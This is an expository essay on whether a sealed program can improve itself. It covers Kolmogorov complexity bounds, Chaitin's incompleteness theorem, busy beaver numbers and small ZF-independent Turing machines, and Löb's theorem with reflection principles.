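The theorems about gates concern judging a proposed update. Another argument is that a program sealed off from the world could never produce a real improvement, because computation adds almost no information to what the program already contains. The claim about information is correct, given a suitable measure, but the conclusion doesn't follow because information is not a measure of ability.

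### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

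The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. A program in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is.

By this measure, a whole can be simpler than its parts. A very short program prints every string of a million bits, although most of those strings have a complexity near a million bits. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies the same idea to physics. If the laws of nature fit into 500 bits and determine everything else, the entire history of the universe has a complexity of about 500 bits. A single planet has far more, because a program that prints only the planet must also specify where to find it.

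### How much computation can add

Suppose that a program p runs without any input. Its state after t steps, meaning the full contents of its memory, has a complexity of at most

K(p) + K(t) + c,

where the constant c is the same for every p and t. To prove this, we write a program with three parts: the shortest program that prints p, the shortest program that prints t, and a simulator that runs p for t steps and prints the result. The constant c is the length of the simulator. (This form of the bound assumes a language in which each program marks its own end, so that the simulator can tell the first two parts apart.)

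K(t) is never much larger than the number of binary digits in t, so even a trillion steps add little more than 40 bits. If p halts by itself, we can leave out K(t), because the simulator can run p until it stops. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner of a final contest. The winner's complexity exceeds the program's by at most a constant, however intricate the winner is.

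Yudkowsky's claim that a closed system can never increase its complexity is slightly too strong. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes an exchange in which Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample. A machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own, and each copy does the same. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be no more complex than the first. Some machine in the series must therefore build one more complex than itself. The increase is still bounded, since the nth machine's complexity exceeds the first one's by at most K(n) plus a constant.

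### From complexity to self-improvement

One argument against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each version of a system designs a better one, is that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Mahoney (2008) listed this argument in *Is there a model for RSI?* In a later message, which Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney restricted the term to systems that use no outside information, which excludes machine learning, education and evolution. Yampolskiy (2015) repeats the argument in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and reports a related proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy infers that such a series could gain very little knowledge.

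Doubts about self-improving machines are older than this argument. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes how AI researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". They based this on experience with learning programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which worked well at first and then stalled. Hall also traces the idea of a "complexity barrier" to von Neumann's work on self-copying machines. Hall thinks these programs' failures showed only the limits of particular systems, and cites the scientific community as a learner with no apparent upper limit.

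The bound on complexity would turn this experience into a theorem if greater ability required greater complexity. Yampolskiy assumes that it does when he asks whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". A Twitter user, @atroyn, tried to prove it, in an argument that *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions from the available information.
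2. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a less intelligent one.
3. To improve itself, a program would have to output a program more complex than itself.
4. No program can do this, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

Step 2 is false. One comment on the post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second is simpler and more accurate. The post argues more generally that a program that approximates ideal reasoning from evidence can be quite short, while a poor reasoner can be extremely complex, because a full description has to include its particular mistakes.

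More charitably, @atroyn may have meant the shortest program that achieves a given accuracy. No program that predicts better can be shorter than that one. But the bound allows a program to output something slightly more complex than itself, and developers have no reason to start with the shortest possible program.

Shane Legg proved a result that comes closer to supporting step 2. If a predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n, its own complexity must be at least about n. The proof again uses a program that runs the predictor and does the opposite. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every term of the resulting sequence wrong. A predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself, so the mailing-list post *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement* is wrong to say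 Legg showed that an agent cannot predict any system more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that begins with a million coin tosses and then continues with zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a tiny program that always predicts a repeat of the last symbol will eventually be right every time.

Yudkowsky identifies the error in a version of the argument that uses the halting problem. A program that solves the halting problem for every program up to size N must have a complexity of roughly N or more. People infer that a program can solve more problems if it raises its complexity, but this confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one. Storing the results of a million coin tosses in a program's memory raises its complexity by about a million bits but doesn't make it better at mathematics.

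Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure speed. McCabe points out that a billion PCs have a complexity not vastly greater than that of one PC, though they can do far more work. Another comment on the reply to @atroyn gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after 10^20 games already plays far better than AlphaZero after one game, but the two have almost the same complexity because a few characters in the code set the number of games.

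Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction that avoids complexity. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was part of what the original program did, so the original could solve the problem after all. This works only if "can solve" covers everything a program's successors will ever do. In that sense no program improves itself, but equally, as Yudkowsky jokes, Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. (A very small program can in this sense contain a civilisation.)

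The argument is right about facts that depend on chance. If somebody tosses a coin in secret, neither a sealed program nor any successor it designs can work out the result. But real AI systems take in enormous amounts of data, and they can get better at using what they already have.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin used Kolmogorov complexity to prove a version of Gödel's first theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s. Let T be a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q). Then there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(s) > L" for any string s. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings, because only finitely many programs have L bits or fewer.

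1. Let P be a program that goes through the proofs in T until it finds one of a statement of the form "K(s) > L". It then prints that string s and stops.
2. P has to contain a proof checker for T, whose length is fixed, and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits. We can therefore choose L to be larger than the length of P. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, for example, L could be 11,000, because writing down 11,000 takes only 14 bits.
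3. Suppose that T proves a statement of this form. P then finds such a proof and prints its string s. P is shorter than L bits, so K(s) is less than L.
4. T can verify this computation step by step, so it also proves that K(s) is not greater than L. T is then inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

The idea comes from Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can name in fewer than thirteen words", a phrase that seems to name the number in twelve. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can calculate a suitable L from a description of T. With the figures above, T could not prove of any particular one-megabyte file that its complexity is over 11,000 bits, although nearly all such files have a complexity of about 8 million bits.

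### Whether theorems can outweigh axioms

Chaitin drew a much broader conclusion, writing in 1974 that theorems cannot be deduced from axioms that contain less information. He later compared this to getting a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. If he were right, the complexity of a sealed reasoner's axioms would limit its mathematics after all. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) still quotes his view that any formal theory captures only an infinitesimal part of mathematics, because the theory has finite complexity and mathematics has infinite complexity.

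The principle is false if "information" means Kolmogorov complexity. PA proves "n = n" for every number n. If n has a million random digits, this theorem has a complexity of over 3 million bits, but a short program can list all of PA's axioms. Salehi's *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) collects criticisms of the principle. Michiel van Lambalgen concluded in 1989 that the complexity of the axioms is not a good measure of information. Don Fallis observed in 1996 that a sound system has infinitely many theorems, and only finitely many of them can be less complex than the system. Raatikainen explained in 1998 that Chaitin had misread his own theorem, which restricts what T can prove about the complexity of strings, as a restriction on the complexity of T's theorems.

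In 1992 Chaitin partly retreated. He accepted that any axioms with infinitely many theorems have theorems of arbitrarily high complexity, and he restated his principle as a limit on theorems that assert a specific object's complexity. As Salehi notes, the restated principle is just the incompleteness theorem.

The value of L depends heavily on the programming language, so it is not a reliable measure of how strong a theory is. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Raatikainen's observation that, for any theory, some languages make L zero and others make it as large as one likes. Suppose the empty program in some language searches T's proofs for a statement "K(s) > 0" and prints s if it finds one. If T proved such a statement, the empty program would print s, making K(s) 0 and the statement false. So in this language L is 0, however powerful T is. L is large in a language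 where every working program has to begin with a million zeros, because T can then easily prove that every string has a complexity of at least a million.

Even in a fixed language, L is a poor measure of a theory's strength. Salehi proves that an infinite sequence of theories, each strictly stronger than the one before, lies between Q and a single consistent extension of Q. For each theory, let L be the smallest number that works. L can't fall as the theories get stronger, and it can't exceed its value for the extension. Since L is a whole number, it must eventually stop rising, so infinitely many theories of different strengths have the same L.

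The complexity of a system's axioms is also a poor measure of what the system can prove. Adding "n = n" to PA as an axiom, for some random million-digit n, would make the axioms much more complex without allowing PA to prove anything new.

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to repair the principle by measuring a sentence by its complexity minus its length. Salehi objects that every theory proves "if a contradiction holds, then S" for any sentence S, because it is a truth of logic. This theorem is only slightly longer than S and about as complex, so it scores almost as high. Since there is no limit to how high S can score, there is also no limit to how high a theory's theorems can score.

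### Whether outside information helps with mathematics

Yudkowsky also argues that opening a closed system to the world adds very little to the mathematics it could do in principle. With unlimited memory and time, a sealed program could simulate every possible sensory experience up to some length, along with its own reaction to each. If it would recognise a brilliant proof written in the sky, it would also recognise that proof in a simulation. The exception would be a light in the sky that correctly signalled which programs halt. But Yudkowsky thinks a reasoner could learn from such a light only if its makers had built it to trust the light and the light happened to be truthful.

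In reply to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Wei Dai disputed the need for built-in trust. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, had imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour. The buyers cannot look inside a box or directly check an answer of "never halts". Dai pointed out that they could use the box to obtain proofs. For a mathematical statement A, they write a program that searches for a proof of A and halts only if the first bit of the proof it finds is 1. The box's answer gives them that bit, and similar questions give them the rest, so they can check the finished proof themselves. After enough hard proofs, they would have good evidence that the box was far more powerful than they were.

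Dai is right that the buyers could come to trust the box through evidence. But the evidence could not distinguish a true solver from a device with huge but finite computing power that guesses when it runs out of time. A sealed program with unlimited time could also have found every proof the buyers checked. The buyers would learn something beyond the program's reach only by accepting answers they could not prove, which would require trusting the box on cases unlike those they had tested.

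The two returned to the subject after Dai (2009) asked, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, how an AI should handle uncertainty if the universe might be uncomputable. Yudkowsky answered that people's reasoning about uncomputable things may still be computable. If so, Solomonoff induction includes that reasoning among the methods it considers. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting that combines every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with short programs. This reply compares reasoners who receive the same observations, so it does not show that a reasoner could do without observations.

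Scott Aaronson objected that Yudkowsky's claim ignores limits on computing power. Going through every possible 100-bit message takes 2^100 simulations, which would last about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but take exponentially long to find, which is essentially the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If they are right, an outside source can give a reasoner proofs that it could not have found in the time available but can check without trusting the source. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues more generally that the resources a computation requires matter to what counts as mathematical knowledge.

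Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed unlimited, though finite, computing power, and agreed that without that assumption a larger environment could outsmart a reasoner. His claim is therefore about what a sealed program could do in principle. A real AI system has limited time and memory, so it can learn a great deal of mathematics from a textbook.

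## How a small program can contain a powerful reasoner without contradiction

A sealed program gains almost no information as it runs, but with enough time and memory it could still do a great deal of mathematics. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program of about 400 bits that simulates an entire universe. Life evolves there and, after trillions of years or more, builds a civilisation spanning many galaxies. A message then appears across the simulated sky, containing a mathematical problem, instructions for replying, and a threat to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong.

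The civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits, because a 400-bit program generates all of it. No program can solve the halting problem for every program much longer than itself. But after trillions of years of mathematics, the civilisation could presumably solve it for many programs longer than a few hundred bits. This isn't a contradiction, because a reasoner can solve an enormous number of long problems and still fail on a short one.

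The figure of 400 bits is only an illustration. Nobody knows how short a program for a universe with life could be, and some readers objected that the starting conditions of our universe might take far more bits to specify than its laws. The argument works just as well for 4,000 bits or 4 million.

### A question the civilisation cannot answer

Suppose we can send the civilisation any program P and ask whether P ever halts. It may reply "halts" or "never halts", or it may never reply. Suppose also that its replies are always correct, perhaps because the threat makes its mathematicians very careful.

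A program only slightly longer than 400 bits can list all these replies. It runs one copy of the simulation for each P, advancing each copy a few steps per round, and prints the replies as they arrive. The extra c bits are the code that delivers questions and reads replies. c doesn't grow as the civilisation learns more, because the original 400 bits generate every book and proof the civilisation produces.

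We can now use the diagonal method. By the recursion theorem, there is a program D that does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code.
2. It runs the simulation and asks the civilisation whether D halts.
3. If the reply is "never halts", D halts. If the reply is "halts", D loops forever.

D is about 400 + c bits long, for a slightly larger c. Either reply would be wrong, so a civilisation that never makes mistakes never replies. D therefore waits forever and never halts. The mathematicians can read D's code and may recognise their own universe in it, but if they announced that D never halts, D would halt.

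The proof produces a short program for which the civilisation cannot settle whether it halts, but it places no limit on how many other programs the civilisation can settle. Given enough time and memory, the civilisation can confirm that any halting program halts, however long the program is, by running it. It can also prove that many other programs never halt. The proof does not rule out that the civilisation could settle the Riemann hypothesis and every other open problem that human mathematicians have posed.

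The starting program doesn't need to contain any of this mathematics. Yudkowsky traces the civilisation's beliefs back to natural selection, which keeps whatever works and eventually produces creatures that generalise from experience. The first intelligent ones notice that PA has never led to a contradiction and conclude that it probably never will. They can't prove this in PA, but they can rely on it in their later work. Such conclusions can be wrong, so a real civilisation might give a false reply about D instead of no reply, but it still couldn't give a correct one.

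### Why one mind can be more complex than its universe

Yudkowsky points out that a person who wrote the 400-bit program would be much more complex than the civilisation inside it. This is possible because a whole can have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than its parts. For example, a program that prints every string of a given length needs only the length, but a program that prints one particular string usually has to specify which one.

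Similarly, a program that prints a description of one mind in the civilisation needs the original 400 bits and directions for finding that mind. If there are 10^30 minds, about 100 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so none has a complexity much above 500 bits. For a typical mind to have a complexity of a trillion bits, the simulation would have to contain roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 different minds. Yudkowsky is considering universes of this size, including ones that contain every possible outcome of each quantum event.

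The extra complexity doesn't make one mind more powerful than the civilisation, which has that mind's work and everyone else's. But a part can contain useful information that the whole doesn't identify. For example, the list of all 1,000-bit strings includes one that would let us solve the halting problem for every program of up to 1,000 bits, in a suitable programming language. This string, which Aaronson describes in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, gives the first 1,000 binary digits of the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. We could run all programs in rotation and add up the probabilities of those that halt. Once the total reached the number given by the string, any program of up to 1,000 bits that was still running would never halt. Printing the full list doesn't help, because nothing in it marks the right string.

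### The best possible halting solver

The argument about D also applies to any program meant to solve the halting problem for all programs up to some length. A solver of K bits must fail on some program of about K + c bits, so it can't handle every program up to a length much greater than its own.

Yudkowsky warned that this is only an upper limit, and that actual solvers would do far worse. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if some 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. A commenter replied that such a machine does exist. The argument is easiest to follow with programs. Of all the programs shorter than N bits that halt, let B be the one that runs longest. Now write a solver that contains the text of B and, given any program P shorter than N bits, does the following:

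1. It runs B until B halts, and counts the steps.
2. It runs P for the same number of steps.
3. It answers "halts" if P has halted by then, and "never halts" if not.

The solver is always right, because no program shorter than N bits runs longer than B and then halts. The solver's length is the length of B plus a constant for the simulator. Some program of about N bits therefore solves the halting problem for all programs shorter than N bits, so the upper limit is nearly exact.

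The commenter first claimed that the same holds for Turing machines, so 500 states would cover all machines with up to 400. Another reader questioned this step, and the commenter withdrew the figure. A Turing machine can't read its own table of rules, so it needs extra states to write out a description of B before it can count B's steps. But the commenter cited a proof that a machine with fewer than 3N + 6 states can print a number at least as large as the longest running time of any N-state machine that halts. For N = 50, this takes fewer than 156 states and leaves over 340 for the simulator, so Yudkowsky's claim was still wrong. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but added that even a superintelligence could not obtain this machine without a method of reasoning that would eventually make a mistake.

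He was right about that, because a method that correctly identified the solver for every N would solve the halting problem. We could list the candidate solvers for a given N and reject each one whose chosen program did not run long enough, but we would have no general way to confirm that a remaining candidate was correct. The correct solver's answers would also take at least as long as B takes to run. The solver contains no mathematical insight, and anyone who chose it without a proof would be right only by luck.

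### How far small machines can run

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver numbers in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether any such machine halts by running it for that many steps. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, since such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

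The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine with this running time in 1989. Starting from x = 0, the machine in effect repeats one rule:

- If x is a multiple of 3, replace it with (5x + 18)/3.
- If x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, replace it with (5x + 22)/3.
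- If x leaves a remainder of 2, halt.

This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. The machine takes tens of millions of steps because it updates x by moving back and forth along the tape.

The difficult part was proving that any five-state machine that runs longer than this never halts. There are over 16 trillion five-state machines, but Blanchard and colleagues needed to check only 181,385,789 of them because the rest were redundant. They proved the result in the proof assistant Coq. Automated methods handled all but 13 machines, which each needed its own proof that it never halts. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5).

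BB(6) is vastly larger. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, an anonymous contributor called mxdys proved in June 2025 that it is above

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1.

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by 10 billion zeros. As Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains, 10↑↑4 already has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe. We read the expression from the right, starting with 10↑↑8.1, which lies between a tower of eight tens and a tower of nine. The next step produces a tower with that many tens, and the last step produces a tower whose height is the resulting number.

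A six-state machine can run for this long by nesting loops. In a comment on Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, the busy beaver researcher Shawn Ligocki explains that the new record holder works much like the five-state one. Both repeatedly replace a number with a larger one and halt if the result leaves a certain remainder when divided. The five-state machine roughly multiplies the number by 5/3, while the six-state machine replaces it with something like a tower of powers whose height is that number.

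The exact value of BB(6) is unknown. On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, counting equivalent machines as one. The number had been 964 on 8 September, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), which attributes much of September's progress to AI systems. Some of the remaining machines may be much harder to decide. One, called Antihydra, almost certainly never halts, but proving this would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture.

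Busy beaver numbers also show how far actual reasoners fall short of the upper limit. Even with computers, human mathematicians have determined which machines halt for all five-state machines but not for all six-state machines. The rules of any five-state machine fit into about 44 bits, and those of any six-state machine into about 56, so mathematicians have settled every case only up to a size somewhere in that range. A description of even one mathematician's brain would presumably take vastly more bits. Yudkowsky was right that a reasoner's size is a poor guide to how many halting problems it will solve, though he was wrong that no 500-state machine could solve the halting problem for all 50-state machines.

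### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Small machines can also encode famous mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so a proof of the value of BB(25) would in effect have to settle that conjecture. Other machines encode questions that ZF cannot answer at all, if it is consistent:

1. Let M be a machine that goes through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. M runs forever if and only if ZF is consistent.
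2. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZF does not prove that M runs forever.
3. Let n be the number of states in M, and suppose that ZF proves "BB(n) = k" for some particular number k. ZF can also prove that M hasn't halted after k steps, by following the computation. It can then infer that M never halts, which contradicts step 2.

ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB(n), or of BB(m) for any larger m. People who accept that ZF is consistent can still conclude that M runs forever, and suitable stronger theories can prove that it does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* reports Oscar Cunningham's observation that PA could prove ZF consistent if we added the true value of BB(n) to PA as an axiom.

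The argument works for any M, but a straightforward design would have an enormous number of states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example with a modest number of states, 7,910. They wrote it in their own programming language and translated the result into a Turing machine. The machine saves states by writing a compact program on its tape and running it with a small interpreter. The program tests a statement about graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of a stronger theory, rather than searching through ZF's proofs. Friedman has not published a proof of this link. Stefan O'Rear soon built a smaller machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF.

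BusyBeaverWiki lists the later improvements. The main steps are:

| States | Date | Discoverer | AI help listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT for the design, Claude for the formal proof |
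| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the design, GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof |

The three smallest machines come with formal proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq). These proofs matter because nobody can test such a machine by running it until it finishes. The recent progress came from more compact designs and doesn't reveal any new weakness in ZF. The 215-state machine is also the smallest listed whose behaviour PA can't settle, since PA is weaker than ZF.

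The first busy beaver number whose value ZF cannot prove is therefore between BB(6) and BB(215). In his 2020 survey, Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20), nor PA the value of BB(10). The smallest known machine for ZF then had 748 states, but only two or three people had worked on shrinking it, and he saw no reason to think they were near the minimum. He also noted that five- and six-state machines already lead to problems like the Collatz conjecture. After the new bound on BB(6) in 2025, he suggested that ZF might fail at 7, 8 or 9 states. When a reader asked why, he said he had no idea where the threshold was but thought he should lower his estimate.

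In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed at a different limit, the largest n for which humanity's descendants would ever agree on the value of BB(n), given infinite space and time. He suggested 15 or perhaps 20, and "surely not 100". Aaronson's conjectures are about fixed theories, whereas Yudkowsky's civilisation could keep adopting new axioms. Aaronson allows that for every n some stronger set theory might prove the value of BB(n), but no systematic method could find all these theories, because such a method would make busy beaver numbers computable.

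Yudkowsky rules out 100 with another form of the argument about D. Suppose a machine with at most 100 states simulates a civilisation until the civilisation announces a value for BB(100), then runs for that many more steps and halts. If the value were correct, the machine would run for more than BB(100) steps, which is impossible. This limits our own descendants only if a civilisation equivalent to theirs fits into such a small machine. Yudkowsky thinks one does, and accepts that a self-improving mind without sensory input should therefore be unable to determine BB(100).

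He also guessed that some machine with about 15 states contains a vast civilisation and eventually halts. The bound on BB(6) makes it plausible that a 15-state machine could run long enough for a civilisation to evolve. But the known record holders do repetitive arithmetic, and a long running time doesn't imply that anything evolves. Yedidia and Aaronson mention a universal machine, one that can simulate any other, with only two states and three symbols. However, such small universal machines need a very complicated description of the other machine on their tape, and a busy beaver starts with a blank tape.

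## Löb's theorem and what a reasoner gains by adding axioms

A reasoner that cannot settle a question with its present axioms can adopt new ones. A natural candidate is the claim that the present axioms are reliable, since anyone who uses them presumably believes this already. Löb's theorem determines how much of this claim the present axioms can prove.

### The theorem and its proof

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □H. H is true if T proves it and false if T doesn't, so neither possibility looks absurd. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove H. At a referee's suggestion, he stated the result in a more general form, which is now called Löb's theorem:

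If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's question is a special case, because H ↔ □H implies □H → H. The theorem holds for any formal system that satisfies the three conditions used earlier to prove the second incompleteness theorem:

- C1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- C2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- C3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

The proof resembles a paradox that Löb describes at the end of his paper, an argument that would prove any statement A, however absurd. It uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose the sentence is true. Then A follows. So if the sentence is true, A is true, which is what the sentence claims. The sentence is therefore true, and so is A.

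Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in T". Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ", and assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then T proves "if L is provable, then φ". T also proves that L is provable, because it can check the proof. So T proves φ.
2. Hence, if L is provable, φ is provable.
3. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if L is provable, then φ.
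4. That conditional is L itself. T can carry out all the reasoning so far, so T proves L.
5. T can therefore also prove that L is provable. By step 3, T proves φ.

This is not a paradox because step 3 assumes "if φ is provable, then φ", which T may be unable to prove. That assumption is substantive, unlike the trivial "if φ is true, then φ".

In symbols, the proof runs as follows. Every line is a theorem of T.

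1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from 1 by C1
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from 2 by C2
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from 3 by C2
5. □L → □□L, by C3
6. □L → □φ, from 4 and 5
7. □φ → φ, by assumption
8. □L → φ, from 6 and 7
9. L, from 1 and 8
10. □L, from 9 by C1
11. φ, from 8 and 10

T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes the system GL, which adds this formula to the basic rules for □. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL yields exactly the general laws about provability in PA that PA can prove, as long as the laws use only □ and words such as "not" and "if". A program can decide whether a formula is one of these laws, although no program can decide which arithmetical sentences PA proves. This makes GL useful for studying programs that reason about each other's proofs.

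### Its relation to the second incompleteness theorem

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we take φ to be 0 = 1. T proves that 0 ≠ 1, so within T the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that Löb's theorem for PA amounts to the second incompleteness theorem for PA + ¬φ. Suppose that PA does not prove φ. Then PA + ¬φ is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. PA proves that PA + ¬φ is consistent exactly when PA does not prove φ, so PA + ¬φ does not prove ¬□φ. Therefore PA does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, or its contrapositive, □φ → φ.

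### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

The reflection principle for T is the scheme □φ → φ, with one statement for each φ. If T is sound, all these statements are true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. For example, suppose that PA doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Then PA doesn't prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" either.

A reasoner can still use its own proofs. Once it has proved φ, it can assert φ and build on it without using the reflection principle. By C1, it can also prove that it has proved φ. It can approve each possible proof individually, because for every number k, T proves "if k codes a proof of φ, then φ". If k does code a proof of φ, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If k doesn't, T can verify this by calculation, and the conditional again follows. But T usually cannot combine these infinitely many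 statements into "if any number codes a proof of φ, then φ". Artemov's series of statements differs from Con(PA) in the same way.

A consistent reasoner need not distrust its own conclusions. If T has proved φ, it also proves the reflection statement □φ → φ, because a conditional follows from its second half. But T has no such guarantee in advance for conclusions it hasn't reached, which matters when a reasoner has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, such as those of a successor. Even then, the lack of a guarantee is not a reason for doubt, since a sound theory never proves that it proves something false.

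Arbital's *Löb's theorem* says the missing reflection statements would massively increase our confidence in PA. But if PA proved them all, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, and so be inconsistent.

A reasoner also can't fill the gap by adopting a reflection principle that covers the new axioms as well as the old ones. By Löb's theorem, the resulting theory would prove every φ, so it would be inconsistent, like PA with Willard's axiom. If the reasoner's old theory T is sound, it can safely add the reflection principle for T, but the new theory won't prove its own reflection principle.

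### When the theorem applies to beliefs

Suppose a doctor whom a patient trusts completely tells her that a treatment will work if she believes it will. If Löb's theorem applied to her beliefs, she could conclude without further evidence that the treatment will work. She would consider the sentence "if I believe this sentence, the treatment will work" and follow the steps of the theorem's proof. The logician Raymond Smullyan popularised examples of this kind.

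Most patients would not be convinced this way, because human beliefs don't meet the conditions. With "I believe φ" in place of □φ, C1 requires a patient to believe that she believes whatever she has concluded. C2 requires her to be certain that she draws the consequences of her beliefs, and C3 requires her to be certain that she is aware of every belief she has. People overlook consequences and are often wrong about what they believe. The proof also needs beliefs to be all or nothing, but people hold most beliefs with some degree of confidence.

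Knowledge differs from both belief and proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logics of knowledge usually include the principle "if one knows A, then A is true", but GL cannot include the corresponding principle for □. People can accept this principle about knowledge without claiming to be infallible, because a false belief doesn't count as knowledge. The principle doesn't identify which of their beliefs are knowledge, so it can't replace a guarantee that their methods of reasoning are sound.

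A program that accepts exactly the theorems of PA satisfies the conditions, with "the program accepts φ" in place of □φ, but a person who merely thinks that PA is reliable does not. They can believe Con(PA) for reasons unrelated to a proof in PA, and can then add it as an axiom.

### Adding consistency as an axiom

Suppose that a reasoner starts with PA and repeatedly adds the statement that its current theory is consistent:

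- T₀ is PA.
- T₁ is T₀ + Con(T₀).
- T₂ is T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

Each theory in the sequence is sound, because PA is sound and each new axiom is therefore true. Each also proves statements that the previous one can't. T₁ proves that a program searching PA for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts, and it proves PA's Gödel sentence. It also proves that PA does not prove Con(PA), since the proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs only the assumption that PA is consistent. T₂ proves the corresponding facts about T₁.

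A new axiom can also shorten proofs of old theorems. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that for every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n in T₁ but no proof in PA of length f(n) or less. So a reasoner with limited time can benefit from Con(PA) even on questions that PA settles in principle.

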